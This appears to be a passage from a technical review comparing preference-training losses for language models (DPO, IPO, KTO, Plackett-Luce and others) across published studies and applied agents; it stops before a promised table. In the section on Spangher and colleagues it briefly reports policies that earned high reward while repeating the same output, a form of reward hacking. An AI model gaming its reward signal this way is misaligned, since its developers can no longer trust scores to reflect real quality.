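Wu and colleagues cite two earlier methods for learning from ranked lists, PRO (Preference Ranking Optimization) and LiPO (Listwise Preference Optimization), as evidence that the order of several answers can provide richer training data than isolated pairs. Their own experiments with the Plackett-Luce loss, published in 2026, only partly support this.

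In the offline experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each prompt. They then used each model's scores to rank four held-out answers and compared the order with the reference ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of answer pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

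They also corrupted the training rankings in two ways. One swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked answer to first place. The robust method in this table assumes that up to 5% of the probability belongs to other rankings:

| Training rankings | Model | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6B | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
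| Clean | 8B | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped in every ranking | 0.6B | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Closest pair swapped in every ranking | 8B | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong answer first in every ranking | 0.6B | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Wrong answer first in every ranking | 8B | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

With clean rankings, Plackett-Luce helped only the larger model, where it ordered about 68% of pairs correctly (a tau of 0.362), compared with 66% for DPO. The robust correction slightly reduced accuracy on clean data and helped most when every ranking had the wrong answer in first place, which is unlikely in practice. When 40% of the rankings had this error, the differences were small, and a stronger correction, with a limit of 10%, did worse than DPO on both models.

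These scores measure how well a model ranks existing answers but don't show whether it writes better ones, because it can rank four given answers correctly while assigning most of its probability to other text.

The comparison with DPO also doesn't show what caused the gain. Wu and colleagues describe the DPO baseline as learning from chosen and rejected answers. If it used one pair per prompt, Plackett-Luce used two more answers, and any loss that included them might have performed as well. The cleanest control would train DPO on all six pairs from the same four answers. If the theoretical saving of about 6% from using the exact likelihood roughly holds here, most of any large gain would have to come from the additional answers.

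The online experiment compared training with two and four answers per prompt. The current policy generated the answers, a reward model ranked them, and the policy was trained on the ranking with the Plackett-Luce loss. With two answers, this is an online form of DPO. In the table, the first score for each model is how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's. The second is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the chosen answer in the dataset.

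| Answers per prompt | Robust correction | 0.6B: reward model | 0.6B: GPT-4 | 8B: reward model | 8B: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 61.7% | 7.8% | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| 4 | None | 61.7% | 5.9% | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 2% (0.6B), 5% (8B) | 62.9% | 10.2% | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 2% (0.6B), 5% (8B) | 64.1% | 10.5% | 71.9% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, four answers were no better than two, although they required twice as much generation. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which they say makes more mistakes on a longer list because it has to make finer distinctions. With the correction, four answers did slightly better than two. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, in which case the largest difference between two and four answers in the corrected rows, 71.9% against 69.5%, is six prompts.

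The correction had a larger effect than the length of the list, and it also helped with ordinary pairs. Its effect depended on its setting. For the 0.6B model with two answers, raising the limit from 2% to 5% reduced the reward model's preference from 62.9% to 56.2%. The corrected rows in the table show settings that did well on this same test set, so they overstate the method's performance.

### Fixed answers against new ones

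In *Humanline*, released in September 2025, Liu and colleagues compared offline and online training for both KTO and DPO. Kawin Ethayarajh, the first author of the KTO paper, was the last author of this one. The main experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. For offline training, a copy of that model wrote all the answers in advance. For online training, the current policy wrote eight new answers to each prompt, in rounds of 1,024 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The amount of training data was about the same for both.

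The humanline versions clipped the log of each token's probability ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 and updated the reference model at every step. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The adjusted rates correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | KTO, adjusted | KTO, raw | DPO, adjusted | DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 17.4% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 16.1% |
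| Online | 22.5% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Offline, humanline | 22.2% | 14.7% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Online, humanline | 22.8% | 18.8% | 26.8% | 23.6% |

Moving from offline to online training raised the adjusted win rate by 5 points for KTO and 7 for DPO. KTO and DPO differed by only 0.7 points offline and 2.5 online, and the standard error of a single score is a little over 1 point. KTO's large lead over DPO on Zephyr did not reappear, even though one of KTO's inventors was involved in the experiment.

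Liu and colleagues conclude that the humanline changes close the gap between offline and online training. This holds for win rates adjusted for answer length. KTO's raw win rate, however, rose only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online training, and the KTO model's answers were about a fifth shorter than the online model's. How much of the gap closed depends on how far one trusts the length adjustment. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model.

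The source of the answers also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B with offline DPO separately on two sets of answers to the same prompts. Its adjusted win rate was 48.6% with answers from Llama 3 8B and 56.6% with answers from Gemma 2 9B. This 8-point difference, with the same loss, is larger than any difference between KTO and DPO in the table.

For the online KTO runs, Liu and colleagues first selected the best and worst answers to each prompt, as they did for DPO, and then split them into single examples. They report that this worked better than labelling answers desirable or undesirable by a threshold on the reward score. With a fixed threshold, all eight answers to an easy prompt could count as desirable, leaving the policy no contrast to learn from. KTO doesn't require paired data, but it may still work better when the data contain pairs.

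### Equal settings and equal tuning

In the main KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for every method, but they also found that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For models with 8 billion parameters, they recommend $5\times10^{-6}$ for KTO, compared with a default of $5\times10^{-7}$ for DPO. The shared rate may therefore have put KTO at a disadvantage.

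The default learning rate may have held DPO back as well. It came from earlier experiments on other models and data, and on Zephyr, DPO improved the average score by only 0.2 points over SFT. A policy that training had barely changed would produce the same result. In the later humanline experiments, offline DPO and KTO both used a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the old default, and scored about the same. The model and the optimiser were different, so this doesn't prove that the Zephyr baseline was undertrained, but it makes KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K harder to attribute to the loss alone.

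Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When Ethayarajh and colleagues varied beta and the class weights for KTO on Zephyr, the GSM8K score ranged from 43.0 to 54.0, but they report DPO at only one setting. Using the same beta for two methods doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair, because in the experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, a single shared value would have put DPO, IPO or both at a disadvantage.

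Inventors' experiments are most convincing as evidence of what a method can do. The one-answer test shows that KTO can train a competitive model without pairs, even if better settings would have improved DPO. Such experiments are less reliable for deciding which method is best, since inventors know their own method well and have more reason to improve it than a baseline. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate and beta separately for each loss, using the same number of runs, and train every model on the same answers.

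## Independent controlled comparisons of DPO, IPO, KTO and ranking losses

Several groups that did not invent DPO, IPO or KTO have compared the three methods, using the same models and data for each method within a study. They disagree about which method is best, mostly because their studies differ in tuning, training data and the number of repeated runs.

### Early comparisons

In January 2024, Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO on two versions of Mistral 7B, using ten values of beta from 0.01 to 0.9 for each loss. IPO did badly at first. After consulting IPO's inventors, the company found that its code was summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of averaging them. With the correction, IPO did about as well as DPO and better than KTO.

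Azar and colleagues' formula uses the sum over tokens. Averaging instead sets a much larger target for the gap between whole answers at the same beta. At a beta of 0.1, the averaged loss has a target of 5 nats per token, which amounts to 1,000 nats if both answers have 200 tokens. The summed loss would need a beta of 0.0005 to have the same target. Even the lowest beta in the search gave the summed loss a target of only 50 nats, so the correction may have helped mainly by loosening the regularisation.

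Later in 2024, Meng, Xia and Chen proposed SimPO, a loss that drops the reference model and compares responses by their average log-probability per token. They tuned the learning rate and beta separately for each baseline. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored higher than IPO and KTO in all four settings they tested. They stood to gain from SimPO beating these baselines, but not from any particular ranking among the baselines.

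### DPO and IPO after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough tuning so far in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained models on preference pairs with eight losses, trying at least six values of beta for each loss and usually three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. In the table, the summary score is the share of 500 Reddit posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the comparison summary. ArenaHard uses an AI judge to assess responses to difficult prompts, and the maths score is the average of six tests with checkable answers.

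| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
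| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

DPO and IPO differ by at most about half a point. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of all eight losses, so tuning did not put IPO at a general disadvantage.

The best values of beta were far below the usual 0.1. On Llama 8B, DPO did best at 0.003 and IPO at 0.001, where IPO's target gap is 500 nats. At these settings, once training has opened a gap of 50 nats, DPO's push to widen it is still at 93% of its initial strength and IPO's is at 90%. Both therefore apply nearly the same push to every pair, which helps explain why they performed alike. With a beta of 0.1, the same gap would have reduced DPO's push to about 1%, and IPO would be shrinking the gap towards 5 nats. At the tuned settings, the theoretical differences between the losses, including IPO's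 protection against infinite gaps, hardly matter unless gaps grow to hundreds of nats.

Tuning often mattered more than the choice of loss. ORPO and ASFT score an answer by its odds, the chance of generating it divided by the chance of not generating it. Neither originally had a beta parameter. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, the win rate on summaries rose by 43.4 points for ASFT and 7.0 for ORPO. ASFT's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama 8B rose by 8.3 points.

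### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers, while a pointwise loss scores each answer separately. On ArenaHard with Llama 8B, and on maths with Qwen 14B, all four pairwise losses did better than all four pointwise ones. If a loss's type were unrelated to its performance, the chance of the pairwise losses taking the top four places would be 1 in 70, which Gorbatovski and colleagues report as a p-value of 0.014. The split also held when they averaged each loss's three best settings on Llama 8B, so it does not depend on one lucky configuration.

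The difference was small or absent elsewhere. On summaries, seven of the eight losses scored between 90% and 93%, and a pointwise loss had the highest score. With 500 posts, the standard error of each score is a little over 1 point. The smaller Qwen model also showed no clear split.

More direct evidence comes from changing only how a score enters the loss. ORPO and ASFT use the same score, and Gorbatovski and colleagues built pairwise and pointwise versions of two others:

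| Score | Qwen 7B, pairwise | Qwen 7B, pointwise | Qwen 14B, pairwise | Qwen 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version won all six comparisons, by less than a point on the smaller model and by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the larger one.

KTO is missing from the study by name, but APO-Zero is a close relative. Its loss for a preference pair is

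$$-\sigma\big(\beta s_\theta(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

where $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward. KTO's loss for the same two answers, with equal weights and a reference point of zero, is this expression plus 1. The constant has no effect on training, so the two are the same method. APO-Zero trailed DPO by 1.7 points on ArenaHard, where the margins of error overlap, and by about 2 points on maths at both sizes. It beat DPO by 1.4 points on summaries. KTO's usual estimate of the reference point might change these results, although its benefit was small in Ethayarajh and colleagues' own test.

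Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. A model may score every answer to one prompt high and every answer to another low. These shared levels cancel in a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss keeps raising the scores of preferred answers and lowering those of rejected ones even when their order is already right, which also changes the shared level. To test this, they trained networks with one to eight hidden units on artificial scores, adding a constant to both answers on half of the prompts. They report that the results support this explanation.

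They also argue that the gap should appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because under either type of loss the model has spare capacity on an easy task and runs out of it on a hard one. This claim is hard to test because they judge each task's difficulty largely by how the methods performed on it.

The mathematics supports a weaker version of the explanation. At the reference policy, DPO, IPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all raise the preferred answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's with equal weight, so their first steps point in the same direction. They diverge only once the implicit rewards have changed. If the log-probabilities of both answers fall by the same amount, DPO's gradient weights stay the same, but a pointwise loss weights the two answers differently. KTO's reference point does not fully correct for this, because it is the same for the whole batch.

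### Published settings on a newer model

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (*GAW-PO*, 2026) proposed a version of DPO that penalises some tokens of the rejected answer less than others, and trained models with the older losses as baselines. They started from the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, and trained on about 209,000 of the preference pairs from its original training. Averaged over 11 benchmarks and three runs, DPO scored 41.0, IPO 40.7 and KTO 40.3, compared with 39.9 for the SFT model.

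DPO beat KTO on all 11 benchmarks and IPO on eight. Its average score was 0.7 points higher than KTO's and 0.4 points higher than IPO's. If results on different benchmarks vary independently between runs, the standard error of a difference in averages is about 0.2 points. Chance could then readily explain DPO's lead over IPO, but not its lead over KTO.

These baselines used settings from the original papers, so the test compares the losses without further tuning. When Dutulescu and colleagues varied beta, DPO performed best near 0.02, but their main comparison used 0.1. They did not publish a similar search for IPO or KTO, which might have gained as much or more from tuning.

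The same search shows that a beta that works well in one project can fail in another. DPO lost almost all of its performance on OLMo 3 with a beta of 0.002, but did best on Llama 8B with a beta of 0.003. The learning rate may explain the difference, as it was ten times higher on OLMo 3 ($10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$). A low beta does little to limit the gap, so the learning rate and training length have to keep the policy from moving too far.

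### A sweep of many algorithms on a small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Each algorithm had the same computing budget and a grid of 27 settings: three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of a setting specific to the algorithm. The policy was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless answers in conversations. A 2-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model then judged how often each trained policy beat the SFT model on 200 prompts:

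| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Conversations, 2B judge | Conversations, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| KTO | 52% | 57% | 56% | 59% |
| DRO | 58% | 61% | 52% | 58% |

The abstract lists IPO among the consistently top-performing methods. This is true for summaries, but in conversations IPO did no better than the SFT model and trailed DPO by 18 or 19 points. KTO trailed DPO by 10 to 12 points in every column. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the larger judge was right only about 70% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little, but IPO's deficit in conversations is too large to dismiss.

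A difference between the implementations might explain it. Spangher and colleagues describe their DPO as online, meaning it collected new preferences during training, but they don't describe IPO or KTO this way. Their grid also includes a beta of zero for both DPO and IPO, and some of the best runs used it. Under the standard formulas, a beta of zero would leave DPO with no gradient and IPO with an infinite target, so the setting must mean something else here.

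The researchers' method of choosing runs may also have hurt IPO's results. They selected settings by reward and by word overlap with reference texts before calculating win rates, and they warn that some policies earned high rewards while repeating the same output. For conversations, the chosen IPO run had a learning rate ten times that of the chosen DPO run. If that IPO run exploited the reward model, its poor win rate reflects the selection procedure as well as the loss.

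The study is also not fully independent. Lucas Spangher is a co-author of the DRO paper, and his team talked to the methods' inventors before choosing which settings to search. That should have helped avoid badly configured baselines, and DRO did not perform best.

### Random seeds and a null result

Runs with identical settings can give different scores when the random seed changes the order of the training examples. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, studied this on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. All the losses used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and DPO, IPO and KTO used a beta of 0.1. The stated batch settings imply only about 150 updates per run.

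Li first found that repeated runs were suspiciously alike. The code passed each new seed to most of the training program but not to the part that ordered the data, so runs with different seeds could be exact copies. After fixing the error, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model again with three seeds per loss and tested it on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems:

| Loss | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
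|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.6% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| IPO | 52.5% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| KTO | 51.3% | 53.2% | 48.9% | 51.2% |

Every IPO run beat every DPO run. IPO's lead over DPO is 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.8, based on a standard test for groups with unequal variation. KTO's results overlap with both IPO's and DPO's, and its best and worst runs are more than 4 points apart. A comparison with one run per loss could have ranked KTO first or second, depending on the seed.

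In a separate experiment, Li trained DPO and 19 variants on the same model with five seeds each. To limit false positives across the 19 comparisons, Li divided the usual 5% threshold by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

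The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The following 95% intervals come from Li's averages and standard deviations, without the correction for multiple comparisons:

| Variant | Average lead over DPO | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 4.1 points | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 3.9 points | 0.8 to 6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 2.6 points | −0.2 to 5.4 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 0.7 points | −2.5 to 3.9 | 0.62 |

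ORPO's 4.1-point lead would matter to most developers if it were real, but it failed the strict test. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and two losses with that much variation would have to differ by about 6 points over five seeds to pass. Correcting for 19 candidates is reasonable when searching for a winner, but failing the corrected test is not evidence that the losses perform equally well.

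With five seeds per group, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is only about 20%, even at the uncorrected 5% threshold, not the 80% Li states. Li also equates 0.8 standard deviations with 1 point, but at DPO's level of variation it is closer to 2 points.

It is also unclear what caused the variation in this experiment. According to Li, 12 of the 20 losses still ended training with exactly the same loss value for all five seeds, yet accuracy differed between seeds for all 20. The evaluation always chose the most likely next token, so identical models should have given identical answers. Until someone explains this mismatch, even the intervals above are approximate.

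IPO's lead in the repeated three-seed runs is better evidence that the choice of loss had an effect, but it does not establish that IPO is the better loss. Both methods used a beta of 0.1. At that setting IPO aims for a gap of 5 nats, while DPO keeps widening the gap, so IPO may have done better just by staying closer to the reference policy. A search over DPO's beta could test this. The shared learning rate is another problem, particularly for KTO, whose inventors recommend a higher rate than for DPO. The pairs also came from maths problems, so they contain none of the disagreement between people that motivated IPO.

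All three preference losses also did worse than SFT on the dataset's worked solutions, which reached 54.4%. An online reinforcement-learning method reached 58.0%.

### Model size and answer format

At 7 billion parameters, the order of DPO and IPO reverses in Li's results. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format, while flexible scoring looks for a number elsewhere in the text:

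| Training | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Li calls this a complete reversal of the ranking and attributes it to scale. The largest change, SimPO's rise from last place to first, depends on how answers are scored. With flexible scoring, SimPO ranks fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters. SimPO seems to have taught the model to format its answers better, which is useful but different from reasoning better.

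DPO stays ahead of IPO and KTO under both kinds of scoring. However, Li produced the 7-billion-parameter results before fixing the seeds, so each figure amounts to one run. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point from the limited number of test problems alone, and training adds more variation. Two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters differed by 4 points, which is more than DPO's lead at 7 billion over either IPO (2.5 points) or KTO (3.6 points).

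The largest model also used a different training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. The main runs on smaller models updated all the weights. Li found little difference between the two methods at 3 billion parameters, but strict scores at that size mostly measured formatting. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against an effect of LoRA at 7 billion.

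The choice of loss made almost no difference outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO, IPO and KTO averaged between 59.2% and 59.4% on three general benchmarks, and the model before this training scored 59.3%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, DPO and KTO differed by 0.1 points. Brief training on one kind of problem may not have been enough to reveal general differences between the losses.

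Gorbatovski and colleagues also found an effect of model size, but it was on the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. DPO and IPO performed similarly at every size they tested. They tuned DPO and IPO separately at each size, so Li's reversal may come from using the same settings for models that need different ones.

### The starting model and the subject matter

Developers often have preference data for one kind of text and want the model to do well on another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this with DPO, KTO and three other methods, but not IPO. In one experiment, the human preferences concerned summaries of informal Reddit posts, and the test was summarising news articles. The table gives the share of news articles for which GPT-5-nano preferred the summary from Llama 3.1 8B to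 the reference summary:

| Data for SFT | Data for preference training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reddit | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Reddit | Reddit | 38.3% | 51.1% |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| News | Reddit | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| News, written by a larger model | News, with the larger model's answers preferred | 78.5% | 83.0% |

DPO is far ahead in two rows and KTO in one. KTO has a smaller lead in the last row, and the remaining row is nearly tied. Running only the standard process on Reddit data would suggest that KTO transfers better to news, but adding news articles to the SFT data would reverse that conclusion.

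The first row also goes against Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that KTO tolerates skipping SFT better than DPO does. The task may explain the difference, since the rambling that hurt DPO's results in their conversational task is less of a problem in short summaries.

The best score, 83.4%, came from Llama after SFT alone, in which it imitated the larger model's news summaries. KTO with the same data scored about the same. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how developers adapt a model to new material often matters more than the preference method.

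Training on the larger model's text made the summaries much more alike, a problem known as mode collapse that a win rate for single answers would not reveal. The researchers measured diversity by generating 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and comparing their wording, meaning and logical consistency.

The starting point also had a large effect on safety. Karouzos and colleagues used KTO to train Llama from three starting points on preferences about cybercrime, then tested it on prompts about violence and physical harm. An automatic filter accepted 70.5% of its answers without SFT, 35.5% after SFT on the cybercrime data and 64.1% after SFT on both subjects.

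Gorbatovski and colleagues found that having some SFT data can matter more than how much there is. With about 10% of the available SFT conversations, all eight losses they tested reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score they achieved with the full set. With only 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO generally did better than the other losses, so a comparison that used very little SFT data would favour them.

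### The order of the methods across studies

| Study | Model and data | Tuning and repeats | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, corrected version | Mistral 7B; conversations | Ten values of beta | DPO and IPO level, KTO behind |
| Meng, Xia and Chen | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B; mainly AI-rated answers | Learning rate and beta tuned for each loss | DPO ahead of IPO and KTO |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3B and 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and 14B; summaries, general prompts and maths | At least six values of beta, usually several learning rates | DPO and IPO level; the KTO-like loss behind on maths |
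| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B; summaries | Grid of 27 settings | DPO and IPO close, KTO behind |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B; conversations | Grid of 27 settings | DPO, KTO, IPO |
| Li | Qwen 1.5B; synthetic maths pairs | Shared settings, three seeds | IPO ahead of DPO; KTO uncertain |
| Li | Qwen 7B with LoRA; synthetic maths pairs | Shared settings, effectively one run | DPO, IPO, KTO |
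| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama 8B; Reddit preferences, tested on news | Five combinations of training data | DPO and KTO each ahead in two, one near-tie |
| Dutulescu and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B; mixed preference pairs | Published settings, three runs | DPO ahead of KTO; IPO in between |

The evidence that DPO and IPO generally perform differently is weak. Apart from DPO's lead in the SimPO experiments, the clearest leads for either loss come from studies that used the same settings for both or had unclear implementations. After the most extensive tuning, the two losses scored almost the same on four measures. A developer with a well-tuned DPO setup therefore has little reason to expect a large gain from IPO.

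KTO trails DPO more consistently when both learn from preference pairs. The gap ranges from less than 1 point on the OLMo 3 benchmarks to 12 points in Spangher and colleagues' win rates, but KTO beats DPO with Li's small model and in some of the news experiments. A modest disadvantage is plausible because splitting a pair into two labels discards the information that both answers belong to the same prompt.

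But none of these studies trained KTO on its intended data, ratings that users give to single answers. With such data, the practical alternative to KTO is another pointwise method, such as BCO or DRO, rather than DPO.

The comparisons are even less informative about ranking models, because none of them includes a Plackett-Luce loss, not even Li's comparison of 20 losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues left out methods that learn from ranked lists so that every loss would see the same pairs. The closest method in Spangher and colleagues' study is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Its 75% win rate on summaries was the highest in the study with the larger judge. However, GRPO uses the size of the rewards as well as their order, and generates new answers throughout training, so its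 success is weak evidence about whether a Plackett-Luce loss would beat DPO on the same ranked answers.

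## Use in released models and applied systems

In a lecture on DPO, Lambert describes four recent families of open models. All of them use DPO or a variant of it, and one combines it with a loss for single answers:

| Model | Released | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces, after SFT |
| OLMo 3 | November 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces, after SFT |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO, followed by reinforcement learning |
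| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | DPO and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) in one stage |

Developers who can generate preference pairs cheaply gain little from KTO's ability to train without them. The OLMo 3 team drew on a finding that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than which models wrote them. A developer can therefore pair a preferred answer from a large model, such as Qwen3 32B, with a rejected one from a tiny model, such as Qwen3 0.6B, for every prompt without annotators. Lambert also considers the loss far less important than the base model and the data, which gives developers little reason to replace a working DPO setup.

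For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA used a generative reward model to score the training answers, and ran DPO and BCO in the same stage. NVIDIA may have added BCO, a single-answer loss, because DPO controls only the gap between two answers, while BCO also pushes each answer's own implicit reward up or down. A shortage of pairs is a less likely reason, since DPO needs pairs.

IPO is used in research from Meta. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, with one version based on DPO and another on IPO-MD. They note that IPO-MD does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption, and they also use its way of sampling answers in a version of their DPO method.

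Developers usually describe only the training method they kept. If a technical report doesn't mention IPO or a Plackett-Luce loss, the developers may have found that loss worse, found no difference or never tried it. Two agent projects from 2026 are more informative because their developers also published results for the option they rejected.

### The Bathys search agents

In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two agents that search the web over many steps, from Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. After SFT, they compared KTO with DPO and chose KTO. They released the weights of both agents and part of the KTO data in November 2026.

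The KTO data consisted of 10,672 search trajectories, half desirable and half undesirable. A desirable trajectory was complete, used its tools correctly and ended with an answer that the evidence supported. Undesirable ones included wrong or unsupported answers, timeouts, and searches that continued after the agent had enough evidence. For DPO, Chen and colleagues turned the same source material into 7,080 pairs. They then tested the models on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online:

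| Model | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then KTO | KTO's lead over DPO, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% | 7.5 points (−2 to 17) |
| 27B | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 3.0 points (−6 to 12) |

The intervals are calculated as if the two models' results were independent. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain either lead.

Both models answered the same questions, which could make the comparison more precise, depending on how many questions only one model got right. At 9 billion parameters, KTO's lead of 15 questions would be significant at the 5% level if there were fewer than about 50 such questions. There would be about 100 if the two models' errors were unrelated, and Chen and colleagues do not report the actual number. At 27 billion parameters, the six-question lead would be significant only if the KTO model got right every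 question that the DPO model did.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the two methods used the data in different forms. Both methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a beta of 0.1. Other settings might have suited DPO better, since it made both models worse than SFT alone.

The length of the trajectories could have favoured KTO, whose gradients fade sooner on long answers. In a trajectory with 10,000 trained tokens, an average change of 0.006 nats per token reduces the gradient to about 1% of its maximum. DPO's gradients don't fade on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, so these pairs could do more damage when the policy cannot easily learn them. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

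KTO also lowered the share of searches the agents completed, from 87.5% to 79.0% for the smaller model and from 84.5% to 73.5% for the larger one, mostly because of timeouts. If every unfinished search counted as wrong, accuracy on the finished ones rose from 61% to 72% for the smaller model and from 77% to 90% for the larger one. The KTO models therefore seem to have answered less often but more reliably. The rise in timeouts is surprising because the training data marked timeouts as undesirable.

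### A shopping agent that dropped KTO

In *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) tried KTO on a shopping agent based on Qwen3 4B. The agent searches a product catalogue and must recommend an item that meets every requirement in a request. They chose KTO because it could use their successful and failed trajectories without pairing them.

The agent solved 32 of 75 test problems both before and after KTO, so its developers kept the earlier model. Success rose by 4.3 percentage points on problems with vouchers and fell by 3.6 points on single-product problems. The developers interpret these changes as a shift in the agent's abilities, but the figures match one more problem solved out of 23 and one fewer out of 28, so they are not evidence of a shift.

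A second run used a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.02 and two passes through the data instead of one. It scored 35.1%, compared with 42.7% before KTO. A lower beta lets the policy move further before KTO's gradients fade, which fits the developers' view that this run over-optimised. But the test had only about 75 problems, so each score has a standard error of nearly 6 points. A modest benefit from the first run could have gone undetected, and chance could account for much of the second run's decline.

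### Code that passes or fails its tests

Software tests give each program a single pass or fail label without comparing it to another program. This label is crude, however, because one faulty function can make an otherwise correct program fail.

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) label each function in a generated program separately. A larger model first splits a correct reference program into functions and writes tests for them. The model being trained then fills in the function bodies. To label a function, the researchers insert it into the otherwise unchanged reference program and run its tests, so a correct function can receive a positive label even if the generated program fails. Their loss adds a KTO term for individual functions to the usual KTO term for the whole program.

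For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the results on the two hardest benchmarks were:

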